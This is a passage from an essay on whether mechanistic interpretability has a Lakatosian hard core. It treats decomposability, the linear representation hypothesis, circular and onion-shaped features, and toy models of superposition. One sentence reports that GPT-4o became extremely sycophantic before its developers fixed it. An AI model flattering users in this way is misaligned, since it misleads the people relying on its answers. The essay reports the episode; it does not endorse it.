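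Olah and colleagues found a layer with a clean car detector, whose signal the next layer spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They could have concluded that networks do not break down into understandable pieces, but they blamed the choice of neurons as the pieces instead. They took the spreading as a sign that the network packs features together to save neurons, and hoped to "unfold" such neurons into pure features. When researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, they changed their view of what the parts are but still assumed that there are parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) still lists among the field's key assumptions that an algorithm simpler than the network can explain its behaviour. Even researchers who use parameter decomposition, which drops features as the basic unit, assume that networks break down into understandable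 parts.

The thin thesis therefore passes the survival and blame tests, and it seems to pass the exit test too. *Zoom In* says that losing universality, "unlike the first two claims", would not be completely fatal to research on circuits, and the critics who reject decomposability tend to reject the whole field.

### What is a feature?

The thin thesis predicts nothing on its own. A researcher who cannot make sense of a neuron, a direction or a latent can always say that it was the wrong part. A breakdown also always exists in a trivial sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the complete record of a network's arithmetic on some input explains the output, and amounts to a formal proof of it, but is neither short nor illuminating. Claims about particular circuits are easier to test. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when somebody edits its weights,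 and that prediction can fail. But the failure would count only against that account of that circuit. To get a prediction from the thin thesis, one has to say what kind of part to look for, which requires a definition of "feature".

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a number to each input. Every neuron fits this definition, including the one that responds to cats and cars. The glossary therefore also defines a "meaningful feature" as one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. This second definition is still too loose, because people can put "a cat or the front of a car" into words. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right, and Olah and colleagues count these as real features. The dog neuron and the cat-and-car neuron both respond to either of two things.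 We distinguish them by our sense that the two kinds of dog head belong together, but the network may not sort images as we do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define features as the variables in a network's computation, which researchers have to posit in the way physicists posited subatomic particles. Features can therefore include things that nobody has a word for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation in language models to decide whether some activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. And it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property, for example by inserting the activations while the network processes a text that lacks it.

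In the toy network for "bank", the river direction meets all three criteria. A latent that tracks French input without affecting anything would fail the second, so the definition does rule out some candidates. However, the property "mentions a river or money" also passes. The network's activations are above zero exactly when a text has this property, deleting them ruins the outputs, and inserting them into an unrelated text makes the network respond as if that text mentioned a river or money. The criteria therefore do not distinguish between overlapping candidates that all pass.

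In the most exact definition, which Méloux and colleagues use, a feature is a variable in a simple algorithm, together with a rule that translates the activations of some group of neurons into values of that variable. Running part of the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. This definition is strict enough that one can count the ways to break a network down into features and circuits, and the count is a problem for the thick thesis.

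### Explanatory optimism

The closest thing to a published hard core is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They suppose that a machine has some concepts that humans lack. People could learn some of these from a good explanation, but others might be "alien", meaning that they affect the machine's behaviour in important ways and no explanation could make a human understand them. The strong form of the principle holds that people can understand everything important to a machine's behaviour, and the weak form that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

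They argue that the field needs the principle, because interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false, but they offer no argument that it is true. The principle therefore plays the role of a hard core. Unlike Lakatos's Newtonians, however, they ask for a proof, and they say that a disproof, or sufficiently convincing arguments against the weak form, should lead researchers to consider reorienting their work.

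It is difficult to see how an experiment could refute the principle, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as open to refutation. The principle is that an explanation exists, which could be true even after a long run of failed attempts to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves expect the arguments for the principle to look like existence proofs.

### Are networks too complex to take apart?

Hendrycks and Hiscott attack the thin thesis directly. They start from the premise that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists do not study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists add up the contributions of single neurons.

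Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of scepticism without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose difficulty has not deterred biologists. This is only a partial answer, since complete access to a system does not make it simple. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque, since every weight and activation can be measured. They think this complexity hides regularities, but the ones they have in mind are mostly coarse statistics of the training process, and they leave the "biology" of networks to mechanistic interpretability.

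A better reply to the weather analogy is that meteorologists do divide the atmosphere into parts, such as fronts and storms. The analogy counts against using very small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, representation engineering, finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses those patterns, so it keeps the idea of meaningful parts. But Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people could follow, step by step, how such parts produce a model's behaviour. This doubt does count against the thin thesis, which covers how the parts interact as well as what each one does.

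Their next premise is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model could probably have been far smaller. Explanatory optimists do not promise an explanation that short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that an explanation's length grow more slowly than the number of parameters. If it grew with the square root, for example, a network with a trillion parameters would need about a million symbols, the length of a long novel. Méloux and colleagues also cite pruning studies as evidence that many networks are larger than they need to be. Much of the disagreement is about how long an explanation can be and still be useful, and neither side has agreed on a figure.

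I find the premise about exceptions harder to answer. Networks need much of their complexity for cases that no simple rule covers, and a summary leaves out exactly those cases, where many of the risks lie. The weak form of explanatory optimism could still be true, since one might understand most of a network's behaviour and miss the rest. But that would give little reassurance to a researcher who wants safety guarantees.

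Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite disappointing results from past interpretability research. In one study, saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a model's decision, hardly changed when the experimenters set whole layers of the model to random values. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind's researchers spent months finding the components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

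Potts disputes that the field has produced nothing, citing induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns), whose discovery helped researchers design better models of another type. He concedes that he still has no safety success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding a circuit. Yet Potts draws the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and Hiscott. He writes that current approaches may not deliver the insight people need, but he is optimistic that researchers can find ones that do. On the blame test, he would give up the methods if necessary but keep the aim.

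### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for a different kind of failure by asking whether the field's own standards single out one explanation of a given behaviour. They trained a network small enough to check every possibility, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either.

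They began by listing every subnetwork and running each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates that matched the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These explanations account for the same behaviour by the same standards, but they are incompatible because they differ on which steps the network carries out or where.

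The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates, since the larger runs covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers, which had ten neurons in total, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

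Some of this may be an artefact of easy tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs (plus a little noise), so a labelling can pass by getting very little right. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. Also, a subnetwork that works in isolation may not be the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, which would also require justifying what an explanation leaves out. But they report that preferring the simplest circuit still leaves more than one candidate, and they say anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

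The result challenges the thick thesis but not the thin one, because these networks do break down in understandable ways, but in far too many of them. Méloux and colleagues grant that this may not matter to someone who only wants explanations that predict and control behaviour. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

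It matters more to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that each network contains one true explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. By the same reasoning, a successful network's internal structure probably reflects the structure of the world, and an account that predicts the network's activations layer by layer probably matches that internal structure. This argument may support the claim that a successful account is approximately right, but it doesn't show that only one account is, and the two formulations of mechanics give reason to doubt that.

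### Can one take an "Einstein" latent apart?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the thick thesis on language models. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had conjectured that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might find the "true features" of a network.

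To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same activations. A latent that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations supplied something missing, while one that made it worse duplicated what was already there. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds of latent. The dictionary of 1,536 had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

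So small dictionaries are incomplete. The natural remedy is a bigger dictionary, but bigger dictionaries have latents that aren't atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination, so it can describe the blue square with one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few latents at a time, so it favours the nine combinations over the six basic properties.

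Leask and colleagues checked for this by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It described each of the 49,152 latents with about four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To see whether such breakdowns make sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-latents captured only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the Einstein latent may contain more than these meta-latents describe.

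The experiments directly count only against sparse autoencoders as a way to find canonical units, so a defender of the thick thesis could blame the instrument. Leask and colleagues partly do this by tracing the combined latents to the reward for sparsity. But they also say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all, and advise researchers to choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda are among the co-authors, and nobody took their doubt as a departure from the field. The thick thesis therefore fails the exit test, and it does poorly on blame because insiders question it openly. It may have been closer to the core in 2020, when *Zoom In* ranked its first two claims as the ones essential to the research, but by 2025 it was a hypothesis that researchers could test and give up.

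### Was universality ever part of the core?

Olah and colleagues treated universality differently from the start in *Zoom In*, calling their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four families of vision networks. They warned that similar activations can mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often respond to the same photographs. To test universality properly, researchers would need to characterise several features in detail, find the same ones in many networks, and show that the same weights connect them. Olah and colleagues said it would be extremely strong evidence if biologists found a feature in brains that researchers had first found in artificial networks.

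In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah sounds more confident. He says the same features and circuits form even in networks with different designs and training data, and that he finds the recurrence of circuits the most remarkable part. But being confident in a hypothesis doesn't mean protecting it from refutation. *Zoom In* says that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these stop changing every year. Their work would become less efficient but would still make sense.

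Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between two kinds of universality explains why. The first is that the concepts networks learn converge at sufficient scale. The second concerns the concepts people could learn if someone explained them well, and amounts to explanatory optimism. The field needs some version of the second. Olah and colleagues meant the first, which would make interpretability easier, but a network unlike any other could still have parts that people understand. Universality in their sense was therefore always part of the protective belt. It is more useful there because, unlike the thin thesis, it predicts what researchers should find in the next network they study.

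## Is the linear representation hypothesis part of the hard core?

To find a network's parts, researchers need some idea of what a part looks like. Since 2022 they have usually relied on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a part is a direction in activation space. The idea is older than its name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that, in a language model's word vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" was nearly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

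*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the linear representation hypothesis first among the field's core hypotheses, but people who work on it disagree about its content. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch calls it "folk wisdom" and says his question soon changed from whether it was true to what it meant.

### What does the hypothesis claim?

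As a formula, the hypothesis is

h ≈ x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

Here h is the activation vector, W₁ to Wₙ are fixed directions, one for each feature, and each x measures how strongly its feature is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) also describes the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The toy network for "bank" fits this description exactly, with one direction for rivers and one for money.

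The linear representation hypothesis has little content until someone specifies which features it covers. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates a strong form, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. Lee and colleagues point out that a single non-linear feature would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Its supporters also cannot easily extend their evidence to the new models that keep replacing the ones they studied. The survey notes that physicists do not have this problem, because the universe they study does not suddenly change into a different one.

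Read literally, though, the weak form is true if even one feature is linear, and researchers have found many. In practice, they rely on a claim somewhere between the two forms, that linear tools will find most of what matters. The survey lists nearly forty papers that assume the hypothesis to justify such tools, and six that report counterexamples.

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. They also separate two claims that the literature often runs together. The first is that a feature is linearly readable. This holds if some matrix W and constant vector b exist for which

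average error of (Wh + b) as a prediction of the feature ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher states in advance. The second is that the network uses the representation, which a researcher can show only by intervening.

Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis depends on the test used and the relation studied. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In two language models, the relation between countries and their capitals was linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives was not, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text.

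The proposal makes each claim refutable, but refuting one does not refute the general hypothesis. If the claim about chief executives fails, researchers learn something about how two models represent chief executives. A protective belt works this way, and one of the survey's open problems is an example. Theorists have derived linear structure from the way a model turns its final vector into predictions, so their results hold only for the last layer. But experimenters usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and have found non-linear ones most often in the last. Nobody has explained this discrepancy or, it seems, counted it against the hypothesis.

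*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If an engineer stretches activation space along one axis and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, the network's outputs stay the same, but two directions that were at right angles may no longer be. A claim about right angles therefore has no definite meaning until its author decides whether the stretched version counts as the same representation.

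### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known test of the hypothesis at first seemed to refute it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board. To test whether the network represented the board anyway, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict each square's contents from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly, but non-linear probes got more than 98% of the squares right. The network seemed to have learned the board in a non-linear format. When the researchers altered the activations to change the board, the network's moves suited the altered board, which showed that it was using the representation.

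*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares two ways of labelling discs for linear probes. The probes distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "theirs", relative to the player about to move, with 99% accuracy at the fourth layer.

To explain the difference, let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then the disc is black when s × t is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network represents s and t as directions, a linear probe can recover either of them but cannot multiply them, which is the XOR problem again. A non-linear probe can multiply them, which accounts for Li and colleagues' result. This representation also suits the network's task,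 because the network has to predict both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour.

Finding a linear code after the first probes had failed resembles the discovery of Neptune, in which astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for something else that would explain why Uranus strayed from its orbit. A researcher who treated linearity as part of the core likewise had a reason to keep looking. But Le Verrier calculated where the new planet should be, whereas the linear representation hypothesis predicted only that some set of labels would work, not which one. It also doesn't limit how many sets a researcher may try before giving up the hypothesis.

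The new labels nevertheless explained why one kind of probe had failed and the other had succeeded, and they had a consequence that nobody had used in choosing them. If "mine" and "theirs" are directions that the network uses, adding a suitable vector should flip a disc in its representation of the board and change which moves it treats as legal. Nanda and colleagues tried this, and it worked. By the four questions, the change of labels was not ad hoc in the first or second sense. On the blame test, researchers clearly blamed the labels rather than linearity, and in this instance they were right.

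### Seven days on a circle

Relabelling does not help with features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on language models and clustered the dictionary directions. Then they reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and examined their shapes. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order, roughly on a circle, and in another the months did the same.

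```
                  Monday

       Sunday                Tuesday

    Saturday                   Wednesday

            Friday      Thursday
```

A circle suits calendar arithmetic. Each day is a turn of 360/7, or about 51 degrees, so adding four days to Friday means turning about 206 degrees, to Tuesday. On a straight line from 1 to 7, the same sum would go past the end. On the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points down and to the right, while the step from Thursday to Friday points left, so no single vector moves every day forward by one. By contrast, a single vector was supposed to turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman".

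Some two-dimensional features are not just two one-dimensional ones. *Notes on Geometry Papers* explains that Engels and colleagues defined "reducible" features to tell whether a feature they had found would split further. A place's latitude and longitude, for example, could vary independently and count as two features. The two coordinates of a day cannot vary independently, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

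A stricter test also showed that two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave them problems that involved adding days or months. When the researchers moved the models' activations around the circle, the answers changed predictably.

This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single line. But Engels and colleagues distinguish two claims made under the hypothesis's name. They dispute that every feature lies along a line, but not that activations are sums of features.

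### Did "linear" change its meaning?

Chris Olah replied within a few months, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that his team's definition of 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had confused the same two ideas. One was that features are one-dimensional. The other was that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he reduced to two requirements:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add.
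- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

Features arranged in a circle can still add and scale. If the days of the week lie on a circle, each day has its own direction from the centre. Moving further out in Tuesday's direction makes Tuesday more intense, while changing the angle changes the day. Olah wrote that if multi-dimensional features exist, most work in the field can adapt with little change. But if features do not add and scale, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret weights.

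Lakatos had studied this kind of reply in mathematics. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is set in an imaginary class discussing Leonhard Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube does, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil called Alpha produces a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, answers that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Alpha offers two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which give 3, and Delta adds another clause. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Alpha finally asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the equation.

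Olah widened the definition of "linear" so that the circle became an example of it. This is closer to what Lakatos calls monster-adjustment, which makes a counterexample harmless by describing it differently, than to monster-barring, which would have required Olah to deny that the day of the week is a real feature. If one counts the shared edge and vertices of the joined tetrahedra twice, they become two ordinary polyhedra, each of which satisfies the equation. Olah similarly suggests that one can think of a circular feature as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray. A probe for "Tuesday" can then still find a direction, so he argues that results like Othello-GPT's still support the hypothesis.

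A defender could say that the hypothesis always meant addition and scaling. Lakatos gives the best form of this defence to a pupil called Pi, who says Delta never changed his position. The first mathematicians to study polyhedra had ordinary solids in mind, but a careless definition, "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces", also covered stranger objects, which the critics used as counterexamples. Pi calls this concept-stretching, because the critics refuted a conjecture that nobody had meant to make. On this view, "features correspond to directions" was a careless phrase, and Engels and colleagues took it more literally than anyone had intended.

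There is some documentary support for this. The 2022 definition already contained the weighted sum, and the team promised an appendix explaining how the idea extended to multi-dimensional features. But, as Olah admits, they never published it, so the extension was announced in 2022 but not explained then. Olah also writes that the team has "come to use" the term for mathematical linearity, which suggests that usage shifted, so he doesn't quite claim that the meaning was constant. It is probably fairest to say that the team made two claims in 2022 without distinguishing them, gave up one when it failed, and kept the one it needed more.

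Olah might not object to this description. He says that he is not confident in any of his definitions and that definitions should change as research goes on, and he recommends *Proofs and Refutations* to readers. Lakatos thought that redefinition often drives mathematics forward, but he distinguished changes that add content from monster-barring, which does not. We should therefore judge the new definition by what it rules out.

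### What do addition and scaling rule out?

In August 2024, a month after Olah's note, Csordás, Potts and colleagues published an example in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older type that has to compress everything it has read into one vector, to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude instead of giving each position its own direction. The researchers compare this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

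Decimal numbers work in much the same way. One can store the sequence 2, 1, 7 as 2 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 2.17. All three digits lie on the same line, and one can read the second only after identifying the first and subtracting it, which no weighted sum can do. Csordás and colleagues confirmed that the networks used this code by learning a scaling factor for each position and using it to swap one token for another.

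An onion code satisfies Olah's first requirement, because the layers add, but it violates the second. Making a token's vector ten times longer moves the token to a different place in the sequence instead of making it more intense. The new definition therefore rules out a code that a network can learn. This makes the hypothesis testable, which is a merit, but it is also evidence against the hypothesis as a universal claim. Researchers kept the hypothesis, which was reasonable because the larger recurrent networks in the same study did learn linear codes, and modern language models are much larger and of a different type. If this reasoning is right, onion codes should be rare in large transformers, which could be checked.

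Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that adding one vector for each number loses their order, so a network that represented 2, 1, 7 this way could not distinguish it from 2, 7, 1. Giving every combination of number and position its own direction would solve the problem, but natural language has far too many combinations. They propose that networks multiply a vector for the content by a vector for its role, such as "second" or "subject", and add up the products. When they replaced the real vectors with ones built this way in recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. The fit was looser for three large language models on simple sentences, though it accounted for over 60% of the variation in each.

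This proposal keeps addition and gives the parts more structure, but it does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover them. Zhang and McCoy's method for reading out a role requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An onion code fits the same kind of sum, but its roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another and so not independent. A good fit to a sum therefore doesn't show that the parts have directions of their own. Linear probes did worse at some positions in Zhang and McCoy's gated networks than in their simpler ones. Onion codes are one possible reason, but they did not test for them.

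The redefinition had a clearer success with curves. Olah wrote in his note that neighbouring points on a continuous feature are almost parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart. He suspected that networks bend such features through more dimensions than their basic shape needs to spread the points out. He warned that what looks like leftover noise might be part of the representation. His team had preliminary results on this from a toy model.

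In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found such a curve in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives text as tokens, so it has to compute how many characters each one contains. Its running count of characters lies on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Individual latents are each active for a certain range of counts, which corresponds to a stretch of the curve. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a second one, which represents the line's width, so that the two align as the line fills. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Interventions on these representations changed where the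 model broke lines.

In this case, an earlier note described the expected shape, and a later experiment on a different system found it. Both came from the same company, but nobody chose the curve to match the note. The result mostly supports Olah's first requirement, about addition. His second, about intensity, barely applies, because every text has some character count at every point and it's hard to say what a more intense count of forty would be.

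The claim about addition and scaling meets the three tests for a hard core better than the strong form does. Insiders have criticised the strong form and mostly given it up. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both represent activations as weighted sums, so the claim about addition and scaling has survived changes of tool. Researchers have also blamed other assumptions when predictions failed. In Othello-GPT they blamed the labels, and with the days of the week they blamed the assumption that features are one-dimensional. They can blame the size of the network for the onion representations. Olah's remark about the drawing board shows how much he thinks depends on the claim. But he also says what would make him give it up, which a Newtonian in Lakatos's sense would not do.

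The exit test is less clear. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author agrees that linearity and interpretability are logically independent. Everything in a network might correspond to an understandable feature in some format more complicated than a sum. A researcher who believed this would need new tools but could still hope to take networks apart. By Lakatos's criteria, this evidence suggests that the decomposability thesis belongs to the core of the whole field, and that addition and scaling belong, at least so far, to the core of the work that began in 2022.

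### What happens without a linearity restriction?

Researchers also have a reason to hold on to linearity that has nothing to do with whether networks are linear. To test an explanation, Méloux and colleagues changed a variable in both the algorithm and the network and compared the outputs. In a common version of this test, the variable's new value comes from a run on a second input. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs, the new activation is

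h′ = Rᵀ[(I − P)R h₁ + P R h₂].

R rotates the activation space, and P selects some of the rotated coordinates. The formula takes those coordinates from the second run and the rest from the first, and then Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Researchers train R to make the swap work as well as possible. Because a rotation is linear, the variable has to lie in a linear subspace.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function to replace R and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can then match any network to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched language models whose weights were still random to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence about two people, although the models could not do this task.

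A sufficiently flexible function can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Non-linear probes carry the same risk, so John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe in 2019 to look for grammatical structure in language models. As Lee and colleagues explain, Hewitt and Manning made the probe linear to stop it from learning grammar on its own, and they proposed no hypothesis about networks.

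Some restriction is therefore necessary, but the proof does not require that it be linearity. Researchers could instead limit how complicated the function may be, if they could agree on where to set the limit. Linearity is convenient because it spares them that decision, but it also affects which evidence they collect. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers who do not try non-linear alternatives cannot rule out that these would have worked better. Csordás and colleagues found onion codes because they built an intervention that could detect them, and a researcher with only linear probes would have recorded a failed search.

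## Is superposition part of the hard core or an auxiliary hypothesis?

Even if features are directions, they could be any of many directions. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 seem to work this way, but the neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not. Anyone who expects to understand single neurons assumes both that networks consist of understandable features and that features line up with neurons. The cat-and-car neuron shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

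Superposition attributes the anomaly to the second claim and explains why that claim fails. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. The anomaly becomes an expected result, and the first claim survives.

The superposition hypothesis goes further than was needed to explain polysemantic neurons. In the toy network for "bank", both neurons are polysemantic although there are only two features. Saying that features need not line up with neurons would therefore have been enough to save the idea of understandable features. The additional claim that there are more features than dimensions is bolder and needs its own evidence.

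### Where the idea came from

Sharkey gives a short history in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. As far as he knows, Nguyen and colleagues were the first to identify polysemantic neurons in deep artificial networks, in 2016. Gabriel Goh may have been the first to write about superposition, in the same year. Chris Olah and colleagues were probably the first to suggest that it explains polysemantic neurons, in 2018. In neuroscience the idea may go back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who suggested in 1997 that the visual cortex might use sparse coding. A sparse code has many patterns, possibly more than there are dimensions, but uses only a few for each image.

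Mathematicians had studied a related problem, called compressed sensing. If someone compresses a list of 1,000 numbers into 100, they normally can't recover the original. But if nearly all of the 1,000 numbers are zero, they can often work out which ones aren't and what their values are.

This history affects how much polysemantic neurons count as evidence. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that these neurons led to the hypothesis. If so, the neurons cannot also confirm it on Zahar's test. Worrall's version is more lenient because it asks whether someone could have reached the hypothesis without them, and someone probably could have. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people of very modest fame, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. A researcher who knew this, and who already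 believed in feature directions and sparse coding, had grounds for superposition without having seen a polysemantic neuron.

### Five features in a plane

As far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody before 2022 had clearly shown a neural network representing more features than it has neurons. They wrote that if networks could not do this, one could comfortably dismiss the superposition hypothesis. They therefore built a network small enough to check whether it could.

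Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list, h = Wx, with m entries. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Then it tries to recover the input:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction, b is a list of constants (the biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

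L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles to each other and ignores the rest. Adding another feature never improves performance overall, because the features then disturb one another's outputs, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. The ReLU makes part of this interference harmless by setting negative false signals to zero, and a negative bias can also remove small positive ones.

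Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept only two. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon consists of five vectors of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two vectors further apart is cos 144° = −0.809. If every bias is −0.309 and only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, which is weaker than the input. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get a negative number, which the ReLU turns into 0, so no inactive feature appears active.

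| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

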